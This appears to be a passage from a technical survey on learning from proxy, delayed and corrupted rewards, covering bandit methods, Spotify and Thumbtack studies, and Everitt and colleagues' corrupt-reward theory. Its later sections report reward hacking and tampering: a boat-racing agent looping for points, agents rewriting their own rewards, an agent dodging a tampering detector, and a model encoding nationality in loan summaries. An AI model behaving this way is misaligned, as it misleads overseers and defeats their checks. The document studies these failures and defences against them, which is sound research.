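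Mann and colleagues' forecaster eventually sees every outcome, whatever it predicts. A bandit sees outcomes only for the arms it tries. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out how much a proxy can help in that harder case. After choosing one of K actions, the learner immediately sees one of S possible states, which is the proxy. The loss (the opposite of a reward) depends on the state and arrives d rounds later. Over T rounds, the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, is

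√((K + d)T) if the loss attached to each state can change arbitrarily, and

√((K + min{S, d})T) if each state's average loss stays the same.

The first rate is the one a learner would get without any proxy, because an adversary that can change what the states mean makes the states useless. The second rate is better when there are fewer states than rounds of delay. With 10 actions, 5 states, a delay of 1,000 rounds and 100,000 rounds in total, the first formula gives about 10,050 and the second about 1,220.

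Esposito and colleagues reach the second rate by having the learner wait until it has seen d losses for a given state. After that, whenever the state appears, the learner immediately uses an estimate of the state's average loss instead of waiting for the actual loss. Each state needs its own waiting period, so the gain disappears if there are too many states. The link from actions to states can change at any time without affecting the rate. For example, a product's ratings can rise and fall from day to day, as long as a good rating continues to predict the same outcome.

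Both sets of guarantees assume that the action affects the outcome only through the proxy. In the shop, a pleased click predicts an outcome of 0.35 for A and 0.80 for B, so the assumption fails and neither set applies.

### Combining partial outcomes

A learner can use an imperfect proxy if it keeps track of how uncertain the final outcome remains. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to podcast recommendations at Spotify. The outcome is the number of days on which a listener plays a show during the 60 days after discovering it. For a newly released show, the first complete outcome takes two months to observe, but each day reveals a little more of it.

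Their method is a Bayesian filter that updates its estimates much as the shop's Kalman filter did, but it tracks the average listening on each of 60 days at once. It uses the records of older shows to estimate how high these averages usually are and how strongly they are correlated. Many returning listeners on day 3 therefore raise the forecasts for days 4 to 60. As days pass, observations replace forecasts. The algorithm chooses shows by Thompson sampling, which draws one value for each show from its current probability distribution and recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows with uncertain forecasts therefore still get some recommendations.

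Suppose early and late listening have a correlation of 0.8 across past shows, with both measured in standard deviations. Even if a new show's early average were known exactly, the filter's forecast of the late average would still have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so more first-week listeners cannot reduce the uncertainty below that. A learner that treats early listening as the outcome would instead end up with almost no uncertainty, as the shop's learner did after a hundred biased ratings.

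Zhang and colleagues prove that early feedback multiplies their bound on regret by exp(−V). V, the value of progressive feedback, measures how much information the partial outcomes would add about a show's true average. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, if the audience is very large and no outcomes are complete yet, V is 0.51 and the bound falls to 60% of what it would be without early feedback. If the early data contain no information about the outcome, V is 0 and the bound is the usual one for delayed rewards.

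They simulated the choice between 200 shows using real listening records, and compared four learners that differed in the feedback they used:

| Feedback used | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the listener returned on day two | Regret kept growing at a steady rate |
| Complete 60-day outcomes only | As bad as the day-two proxy until day 60, then improved |
| All partial outcomes, through the filter | Much less regret in the first 60 days |
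| All 60 days at once, which is impossible in practice | Only slightly less regret than the filter |

In another simulation, 60 shows were always available, and each day a new one replaced the oldest. A show left the list at about the time its first complete outcomes arrived, so waiting for them was no better than using the day-two proxy. The filter had less than half the regret of either method.

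Most of this success came from the historical data. When Zhang and colleagues gave the filter an uninformative prior instead of one fitted to past shows, its regret was about as high as that of the learner that waited. The method therefore depends on new shows behaving like old ones. If a new format attracted curious listeners for a week and then lost them, the filter would initially overrate it, then correct its estimate as data from later days arrived.

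Spotify also ran a two-month experiment on hundreds of millions of users. Both groups saw recommendations ranked by expected long-term listening. The first group's rankings estimated how long listeners stay with a show using only complete 60-day outcomes, with a default value for new shows. The second group's rankings also used partial outcomes. Among recently released shows, the second group had nearly 30% more discoveries per recommendation seen and over 50% more active days. Across all shows, it had 7% more active days but slightly fewer discoveries.

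The experiment is strong evidence against simply waiting for the delayed outcome, since the rest of the system was the same for both groups. But neither group's rankings relied on a short-term proxy alone, so the evidence against that approach comes from the simulations and earlier work at Spotify. The live system also ranked shows by the filter's average forecast and didn't explore on purpose, so the experiment tested the filter and not the complete bandit algorithm.

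### Checking a few outcomes

Podcast listening is recorded automatically, but other outcomes cost money to collect. For example, the shop might have to telephone its customers a month after each purchase. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, propose using the proxy to decide which outcomes to pay for. In each round, their Audited Surrogate Bandit (ASB) chooses an action, observes the proxy, and then decides whether to check the outcome. It can check at most B outcomes over T rounds.

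Let h be the forecast of the outcome after the learner has seen the proxy, Y the true outcome, and ρ the probability of a check. Q is 1 if the check takes place and 0 if it doesn't. The learner updates its policy using the corrected signal

Φ = h + (Q/ρ)(Y − h).

Take a buyer of A with a forecast of 0.8, a true outcome of 0.3 and a 25% chance of a check. Without a check, Φ is just the forecast, 0.8. With one, it is 0.8 + 4 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −1.2. This is an impossible outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, but it makes up for the three buyers in four whom the shop doesn't check. On average, Φ is

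0.25 × (−1.2) + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.3,

which is the true outcome. If the shop used Y for checked buyers and h for the rest, the average would be 0.675, still above B's 0.6.

The correction works for any forecast because dividing by ρ exactly offsets how rarely checks occur. If every buyer had the same chance of a check, the shop could get an unbiased estimate by averaging the checked outcomes. Dividing by ρ is necessary when that chance varies with the rating, as it does in ASB.

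The correction requires the learner to know ρ, and the outcome itself must not affect who gets checked. The shop's original survey breaks the second condition, because unhappy buyers were much more likely to answer. Overall, 12% of buyers responded. If the shop used 0.12 as ρ for everyone, Φ would average 0.3, the same as the raw reports, although the true average was 0.72. The correction removes errors in the proxy but not in the later feedback.

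### The price in variance

An unbiased signal can still be very noisy. For a fixed outcome, the variance of Φ is

((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (Y − h)².

In the example, the variance is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so a single value of Φ is typically about 0.87 away from the truth. The shop would need 300 buyers, about 75 of them checked, to reduce the standard error to 0.05. Lowering the check rate to 5% raises the variance to 4.75. At the original check rate, improving the forecast from 0.8 to 0.35 reduces the variance to 0.0075. A bad proxy therefore slows learning but no longer biases the estimate.

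ASB reduces this cost by concentrating its checks on certain rounds. The best probability of a check is proportional to the product of two quantities. The first is how much the outcome matters to the choice between policies. If every policy still under consideration would recommend A to this customer, her outcome can't help to choose between them. The second, available once the rating arrives, is how far the forecast is usually off for that rating.

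Suppose the forecast is typically off by 0.1 after a displeased click and by 0.4 after a pleased one, and that both clicks are equally common and equally relevant. If the shop can check 25% of buyers on average, the best plan is to check 10% of displeased buyers and 40% of pleased ones. The part of the variance that depends on the checks is then 0.25, compared with 0.34 if the shop checks 25% of each group.

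Seeing the proxy first can make a much larger difference in extreme cases. Lee and Kosorok construct a problem with two actions that both give 0.5 in most rounds. In the remaining, informative rounds, the better action gives 1 and the worse one gives 0. The proxy shows whether a round is informative but not which action is better. A learner that sees the proxy first can save its checks for an informative round, so its expected regret never exceeds 0.5. A learner that must decide whether to check before seeing the proxy can have a regret of at least T/(8B) over T rounds with B checks, which is 125 for 100,000 rounds and 100 checks.

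For ASB in general, they prove that regret compared with the best of N policies is at most of order

√(KT log N) × (1 + √(T/B)),

again leaving out some logarithmic factors. If the learner checks every outcome, the last factor is 2. With checks on 3% of outcomes, it is about 6.8. The guarantee holds even if the forecast h is wrong. They also show that no method can avoid the factor √(T/B) in the worst case. Esposito and colleagues could promise faster learning from a proxy because they assumed that it captured the action's whole effect. ASB doesn't need that assumption, but it also can't promise that the proxy will help.

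In simulations with 3,000 checks over 100,000 rounds, ASB had clearly lower regret than versions that relied on only one of the two quantities, checked at random, or used all the checks at the start. Lee and Kosorok then tested it on KuaiRec, a dataset of people watching videos. In each of 22,417 rounds, the learner chose one of five videos. The proxy was whether the person watched for more than seven seconds, and the outcome was the share of the video they watched.

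The test compared ASB with a version that ignored the proxy when choosing which outcomes to check. ASB's advantage was clearest when the budget covered 4–8% of outcomes. At 2%, the initial checks used up most of the budget, and at 24%, both versions saw enough outcomes to learn well. At some budgets, ASB accumulated less regret but ended with a policy that was hardly better. The test supports ASB's way of choosing checks, but it did not include a plain proxy, so it does not show whether ASB is better than one.

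The method also doesn't account for delay, because in its model a checked outcome arrives before the next action, while the shop's telephone call comes a month after the sale. The shop would have to combine ASB with something like the Spotify filter to have a useful forecast in the meantime, and Lee and Kosorok's guarantee doesn't cover that combination.

### Screening a proxy before launch

Companies often compare proxies offline, using logs of past choices to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack found several ways in which this can mislead, and arranged their checks into a protocol with five steps:

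1. Check that arms with a higher average proxy also have a higher average outcome.
2. Check whether a policy that adapts to each user does better than one fixed choice.
3. Replay the log step by step to see how fast a bandit learns from the proxy.
4. Calculate the uncertainty of each estimate correctly.
5. Work out how long the delays will postpone a trustworthy result.

The first step checks for the surrogate paradox. Thumbtack trained its notification system on a same-day signal that correlated with later purchases or bookings among individual users. Across the five messages, however, the correlation was about −0.8, so the system was being trained to favor the messages with the worst outcomes. Measuring the signal over a longer period made the correlation positive. With only five messages, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time, so the result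 was a good reason to investigate but not proof of a problem. With the shop's two products, the correlation could only be +1 or −1, so the test would be almost worthless.

The second step guards against mistaking gains from choosing a good message for gains from personalisation. In a simulation where users' characteristics had no effect on the outcome, an adaptive policy beat random choice by 11.6%. All of that gain came from choosing better messages, and sending everyone a single well-chosen message would have done as well. But that message is hard to identify, because in 31% of runs the best message in the training data was not the best in the test data.

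Replaying the log matters because two proxies can identify the same best policy but provide signals at different rates. In another simulation, one proxy was available after every action and the other after only 10% of actions. The two scored the same in a single estimate from the complete log, but when a bandit learned from them step by step, the more frequent proxy was ahead by 50 percentage points early on. A frequent proxy that is good enough may therefore be a better choice than a sparse one that is closer to the outcome.

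The fourth step concerns false precision. With five arms and random logging, a new policy chooses the logged action only about a fifth of the time, so most of the log provides no direct evidence about it. Analysts can use a model to estimate the missing outcomes, but a wrong model can produce a narrow interval around a wrong estimate. In the forest data, one such estimate had a 95% interval of 0.679 to 0.688, while the true accuracy was 0.729. Methods that relied less on the model gave wider intervals that included the true accuracy.

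In the last step, the team adds up the proxy's delay, the time needed to collect enough data, and the final outcome's delay. More traffic shortens only the data collection. In their simulation, a bandit with a 14-day proxy delay had not settled on a good policy after 60 days.

Thumbtack later ran a new test with a reward chosen by the protocol, but the overall business result showed no improvement. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the five messages performing too similarly in the user group that produced most of the conversions. In the one group where the messages clearly differed, the trained policy did 43% better than random assignment, but they call this finding exploratory. They did not run a randomized comparison between systems trained on the old and new rewards. The protocol can detect bad proxies in data where the answer is known, but whether it leads to better choices in a live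 system is still untested.

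## Reward corruption that more data cannot correct

A few measured outcomes can correct a bad proxy, but only if they are accurate. A learner that can't assume any of its signals are accurate has a harder problem, because a faulty signal in one world can produce exactly the same readings as a sound signal in another. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this problem formally and shows when a learner can overcome it.

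### The corrupt reward model

One of their examples is a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. Another is a real case in which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than a winning boat although it lost every race.

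The model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards, with one addition. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function Cₛ, which turns the true reward into the number the agent receives:

observed reward(s) = Cₛ(true reward(s)).

In a healthy state, Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, it turns every reward into 1, and in the boat race, it raises the observed reward only on the loop through the lagoon. The model treats bugs, broken sensors and badly designed scores alike, but other work separates them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), for example, distinguishes agents that exploit a flaw in the process that computes the reward from agents that modify the process.

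Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its worst-case regret in true reward, which is the largest regret across all the environments the designers consider possible. They use the worst case because the designers don't know which environment the agent will face.

### Two worlds with the same readings

Suppose the robot can stand in the shower, where it reads a reward of 1, or bake cakes, where it reads 0.6. In one possible world, the kitchen reading is right and the shower is worth nothing. In another, the shower is worth 1, while baking is worth 0.4 but a fault in the kitchen makes it read 0.6. Both worlds produce the same readings, so any policy behaves the same way in both. If the robot spends a share x of 100 steps in the shower, its regret is 60x in the first world and 60(1 − x) in the second. The safest policy is to split its time evenly, which limits the regret to 30 in either world.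 Tossing a coin at each step gives the same regret on average.

The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues generalises this argument. Every environment has a mirror twin in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function undoes the flip before it applies the original fault. Let M and m be the highest and lowest total true reward that any policy could collect in the original over t steps. A policy that collects G in the original collects t − G in the twin, where the best possible total is t − m. Its two regrets are therefore

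M − G in the original, and

(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the twin.

The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy in the original environment. Applying the argument to the environment where M − m is largest shows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because every reading is equally likely in both worlds. A Bayesian learner that starts out believing the first world is twice as likely as the second will still believe that after a million readings.

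*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) builds a similar ambiguity into the training of a language model. The model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the automatic checker tests only the last pair. An answer with only the last pair right gets the same reward as a fully correct answer, however many answers the checker scores. High training rewards can also hide corrupted labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced some correct answers in the training data with common wrong ones. Llama models tended to reach high training rewards anyway and then did worse on new problems, but Qwen models generalised well even when almost all labels were corrupt.

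The theorem applies only if any true reward function can occur with any corruption function, so designers must assume some restriction to avoid its conclusion. Assuming that observed rewards are always close to true ones fails for both the shower and the boat, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero.

### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

Everitt and colleagues next make the problem much easier by adding assumptions. The designers can guarantee that some states are safe, meaning that their readings are correct. At most q of the other states, called risky, are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay there. Good states are also common, with at least half of the risky states having a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth having 0.9 or more, and so on.

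Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have an average regret per step of

1 − 1/n,

where n is the number of risky states. Suppose there are ten, with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The agent visits them all and settles in the state that reads 1.0. But that state could really be worth 0.1, while the one that reads 0.1 is worth 1.0. Only two states are then corrupt, good states are as common as before, and the agent loses 0.9 at every step.

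An agent that treats reward purely as evidence, as de Font-Reaulx proposes, has no incentive to inflate its readings, but it can still choose the wrong state. It might distrust a perfect score and settle in the state that reads 0.9, but the same readings fit a world in which that state is worth 0.1 and the lowest-reading state is worth 1.0. If it instead chose the state that reads 0.1, that reading could be correct. Whichever state the agent prefers is the wrong choice in some permitted world, and the worst-case regret is again 0.9.

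The proof assumes that the safe states all give the minimum reward, so the agent cannot limit its losses by staying in them. It also assumes that, after seeing every reading, the agent considers one state strictly better than the rest and commits to it. Nearly every prior belief leads the agent to such a preference. The result covers only the worst case. If the agent's prior matched how often each kind of fault occurs, no other agent could do better on average, but designers who knew those frequencies would already have much of the information that this agent lacks.

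### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the observed reward is too high, no observation from another state can reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can observe one state's reward while in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person there how much reward showering should earn.

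Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, and a corrupt state can distort any reading the agent receives there.

| Feedback | Reading in state 1 | Reading in state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | The same | (0, 1) |

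With ordinary feedback, a fault in either state could explain the readings, so only (1, 0) is impossible. With decoupled feedback, the readings from the two states agree, so any answer except (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt.

In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. The second condition works by majority vote. If at most two states are corrupt, five observation points include at least three uncorrupted ones, whereas four could be split evenly. Ordinary feedback provides only one observation point per state, so it meets this requirement only if no state is corrupt. When the requirement is met, the average regret of the agent that treats reward as evidence falls to zero over time.

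It could take a long time, though. The proof has the agent wander at random, and guarantees that it will finish within an expected

4D × A²ᴰ × S³

steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the longest expected journey between two states by the quickest route. For 25 states, four actions and a longest journey of three steps, this is 768 million steps. A more purposeful agent should need far fewer, but the theorem itself says little about practical speed.

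Everitt and colleagues also compare sources of decoupled feedback. Stories can describe almost any state from almost anywhere, and a supervisor can evaluate the robot's behaviour once the robot is back in the laboratory. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's choices mainly reveal the value of states close to the current one. If the agent always misreads the person's actions in one state as a wish to stay there, and gets no evidence about that state from elsewhere, it may stay in the wrong state indefinitely.

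### Sources that share a fault

The learnability condition doesn't depend on when feedback arrives. Later feedback settles a conflict only if it comes from a source that the same fault doesn't affect. The shop's assistant, which can raise product A's ratings by timing the form, could distort the later reports too if it chose which buyers receive the survey. A telephone call to a random sample of buyers would avoid that problem. But if the charming product description still influences what the buyers say, the call shares a fault with the rating even though it comes a month later.

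This example breaks an assumption behind decoupled feedback, that corruption depends on the state the agent is in and not on the state being evaluated. The assumption suits a broken sensor, but Everitt and colleagues accept that it doesn't suit mistaken human judgements, because people can misjudge a state in the same way wherever the agent is. If the people in the kitchen, the supervisor in the laboratory and all the stories overrate hot showers, a majority vote makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

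Majority voting is also less reliable when faults have a common cause. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and each of five vantage points has a 10% chance of being corrupt and reversing its reading. If the faults are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If a single software bug causes the faults in all five, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single vantage point. The theorem still applies to faults with a common cause, because q can be any number, but q must then be large enough to cover the worst bug, and the designers have to get that number from a source other than the readings.

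Safe states would remove the need for a vote, but they are hard to guarantee. Engineers can test the robot's sensors in the laboratory, but a supervisor there may not know enough about what happens in a bathroom somewhere else to evaluate it. The robot also has to recognise that it really is in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the signal that identifies the current state is itself corrupt. Mistaking a risky state for a safe one would be serious, because the learner completely trusts feedback from a safe state, even when it conflicts with feedback from any number of risky states.

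### Whether a model uses the extra evidence

The theorems assume that the agent draws the right conclusion from its richer data. Nik Khah (2026) tested this assumption on language models in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, using a version of the mirror argument. In the game, one of two options earns a point, and a source reports the result of each round. After four rounds the reports reverse. Either the other option now earns the point or the source has started to report the opposite of every result, and further reports can't show which.

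He then added one verified record, which shows the real result of a round beside what the source said it was. If the two agree, the source is honest. Under the rules, a source that starts lying never stops, so one record is enough. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not write out any reasoning.

| Model | Lying source identified | Honest source cleared, nothing changed | Honest source cleared, payouts swapped |
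|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 93–94% | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen 72B | 100% | 62% | 42% |
| Llama 70B | 99.6% | 74% | 52% |

The models almost always identified a lying source but often labeled an honest source as lying, even in games where the reports never reversed. Irrelevant details affected these judgments. The Qwen models did worse when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5, and Llama did worse when the later of the two answer letters meant "honest".

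Some of the errors may come from misreading the prompt. When the prompt stated the answer for the swapped payouts, Llama was right only 74% of the time. Nik Khah therefore bases his claim mainly on the 38% of cases in which Qwen 72B called an honest source a liar although nothing had changed. When the prompt stated the answer, Qwen 72B made no errors on those cases.

Such a check could do more harm than good if most sources are honest. If one source in twenty lies, and the check flags every liar but also 38% of honest sources, only about 12% of the flagged sources are lying. An agent that reversed every report from a flagged source would mostly be reversing true ones.

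The models usually didn't act on their verdicts about which source was lying. Nik Khah also asked them which of two new options gave a reward, which required reversing a lying source's report. On histories where they had correctly identified the liar in a separate prompt, the Qwen models reversed the report only 12–20% of the time, and Llama 37–44%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones that can reason before answering might do much better. Still, the experiment shows that supplying the right evidence doesn't guarantee that a learner will use it.

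### Choosing at random among good options

When decoupled feedback isn't available, an agent with ordinary rewards can still reduce its worst-case regret by optimising less hard. The agents that lost 0.9 per step all committed to one preferred state, so a fault could be exactly where it would do the most damage. A quantilising agent, an idea that Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, instead visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold τ, and stays there.

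Suppose N states reach the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt and may be worth nothing, and the others are worth at least τ. The expected true reward is therefore at least τ(1 − q/N). If good states are common, N is at least (1 − τ)S, where S is the number of states. The best threshold is then

τ = 1 − √(q/S),

and the average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.97 and the regret is at most 0.06. If the ten risky states above are the whole environment and two may be corrupt, the threshold is 0.55, and the agent picks at random from the five states with an observed reward of 0.6 or more. Suppose the state with an observed reward of 1.0 has a true reward of 0.1, and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1.0. The agent's expected regret is then 0.38, compared with 0.9 if it chose the state with the highest observed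 reward.

Randomness helps because an optimiser seeks out states with exaggerated rewards; it would achieve nothing if faults were scattered at random. The kind of randomness matters too. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one, an agent that occasionally tries a random action will nearly always reach the corrupt state. A quantiliser picks between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of choosing the good one.

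Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each action. Its softmax version picks actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely. The last column shows the average true reward if the agent picks evenly between the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

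| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Its average observed reward was about 0.92, within the quantilisers' range of 0.84 to 0.98, so anyone who saw only observed rewards would have rated the two kinds of agent about equal.

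The quantilisers came close to the even-choice figure with two or four goal tiles. With one goal tile they did much worse, especially at the higher thresholds. The selection rule can't explain this, because every tile's observed reward is 0.1, 0.9 or 1, so all three thresholds select the same tiles. Perhaps the agents sometimes had inaccurate estimates of the goal tile when they chose. The theorem's bound of 0.36 for τ = 0.8 doesn't apply to this grid, since most tiles are poor. Results varied greatly between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile never leaves it.

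For the boat race, Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantiliser could accept a score about 20% lower and choose from many winning routes. But the boat can't earn its score by staying in one place, and the high-scoring policies might all be different ways to circle the lagoon. Their general version therefore uses a more elaborate rule, which requires the candidate policies to earn their rewards in different states. They describe it as unsuitable for practical use because the agent would first have to evaluate every fixed policy.

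### Agents that can change the signal

The theorems also assume a fixed corruption function, so the robot can enter a corrupt state, such as the shower, but can't make other states corrupt. If an agent can damage its own sensor, one action can corrupt every state the agent visits afterwards, and q is no longer small.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) shows how quickly the option to tamper with a reward can ruin learning. Its agent learned a grid task using an internally generated reward. It solved the task in all 20 training runs when it could not tamper with that reward, but in only four of 20 when it had an extra action that let it do so. The average internal reward per episode still rose from 0.592 to 0.637, almost the maximum of 0.640.

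The evidence for language models is more limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which models trained on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1% of cases in new environments. Further training against gaming didn't eliminate the behaviour. According to the review, such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

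Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed an algorithm for agents of this kind. It learns from approval, a person's score for an action that already takes the long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise its next score. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks for approval of the other, the query k. If tampering adds an amount c to whatever score the person gives, the update is

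new θ = old θ + α × (approval of k + c) × ∇ log π(k).

Here θ are the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate, π(k) is the probability of choosing k, and ∇ log π(k) is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. Because c depends on a but not on k, its average effect is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k). The average of ∇ log π(k) is always zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so c has no effect on average.

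Suppose an agent is equally likely to help or to tamper. Helping has an approval of 1, while tampering has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the observed score. If the agent asks for feedback on the action it carries out, it sees 1 for helping and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, half the scores for each queried action include the extra 10. Helping then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to help.

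This protection increases variance. Each score in the example has a standard deviation of 5, so the agent needs about 200 scores for each action before the gap of 1 is twice its standard error.

### How well decoupled approval works

Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by moving a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

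| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Direct access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

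The agent with direct access to true rewards had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval, which uses the update above, had the same rate. But most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which reduced tampering from 78% to 26% among the Q-learning agents. Decoupling then reduced it to 12%. An agent that maximises only its next score has no reason to seek out the blocks, although it will use them if they are in its path.

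The tampering detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate, already trained agent. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

Most of the results come from only two training runs per agent, and the approval was unrealistically good. It came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true rewards, whereas a person would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out. They also consider their assumption about c too strong for many real settings. In particular, it excludes actions that raise only their own scores.

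Suppose tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability p. The average score for tampering is then 10p, while helping still scores 1. Decoupled approval will discourage tampering if p is below 0.1 and encourage it if p is above 0.1. This fits what Uesato and colleagues suggest but leave for others to prove, that the method might still work when such actions are rare enough.

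No direct re-test of decoupled approval seems to have appeared since 2025. The closest experiment is in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Its method also has the agent maximise only its next score, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. This didn't happen when the model learned from an overseer's approval of each step.

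They then replaced the overseer's judgement with an outcome. A frozen copy of a model made the loan decision from the rewritten text, and the quality of that decision became the approval score. The model soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy used it. In this task, the earlier judgement was more reliable than the later, outcome-based signal, which was faulty.

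Farquhar and colleagues describe the frozen-copy method as conceptually related to decoupled approval, which protects the score by basing it on an action drawn independently of the one the agent carries out. The frozen-copy method lacks this separation, because the model's own summary affected the outcome that determined its score. The result is therefore a warning about approval based on outcomes, and it leaves the algorithm of Uesato and colleagues untested on language models.

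## Update rules for rewards with limited corruption

A learner can recover the true reward, or at least limit its losses, if designers can rule out enough of the combinations of true reward and corruption that the no-free-lunch theorem relies on. Two useful limits are a known rate of misreported rewards and a cap on the total amount of corruption.

### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a checker marks each answer as right (1) or wrong (0). It accepts a wrong answer with probability e₀, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right one with probability e₁, the false-negative rate. Wrong answers then receive e₀ on average and right ones receive 1 − e₁, so

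average observed reward = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) × true reward.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, solve this for the true reward and use the result as the learner's reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁).

With e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, an observed reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.6 = −0.17. The corrected reward then averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 for a wrong one.

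The correction requires e₀ + e₁ < 1. This condition also rules out the scenario behind the no-free-lunch theorem in which every right answer is really wrong and vice versa, because the same readings would then imply error rates of 0.7 and 0.9, which add up to 1.6. A designer who knows that the checker is better than chance can therefore dismiss that scenario.

The correction can change which action looks best only when error rates differ between actions. Suppose product A satisfies 50% of buyers and B satisfies 60%, but A's checker is lenient (e₀ = 0.3, e₁ = 0.1) and B's is strict (e₀ = 0.1, e₁ = 0.3). The observed averages are 0.60 for A and 0.46 for B, and the correction restores 0.50 and 0.60.

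The quantity J = 1 − e₀ − e₁, known as Youden's index, measures how well the checker separates right from wrong. As J approaches zero, the corrected rewards become extreme. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards still finds the best policy, but their bound on the number of samples grows with 1/J²:

| e₀ | e₁ | J | A 1 becomes | A 0 becomes | Sample bound, relative to a perfect checker |
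|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.5 | −0.17 | 2.8 times |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 11 | −9 | 400 times |

Small errors in the rates also matter more as J approaches 0. If the learner's estimate of e₀ is 0.01 too low, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.02 instead of 0 in the first row, and 0.17 in the last. At J = 0, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

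When rewards have more than two levels, the learner replaces the two rates with a table of misreporting probabilities and inverts it. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends this model to continuous rewards.

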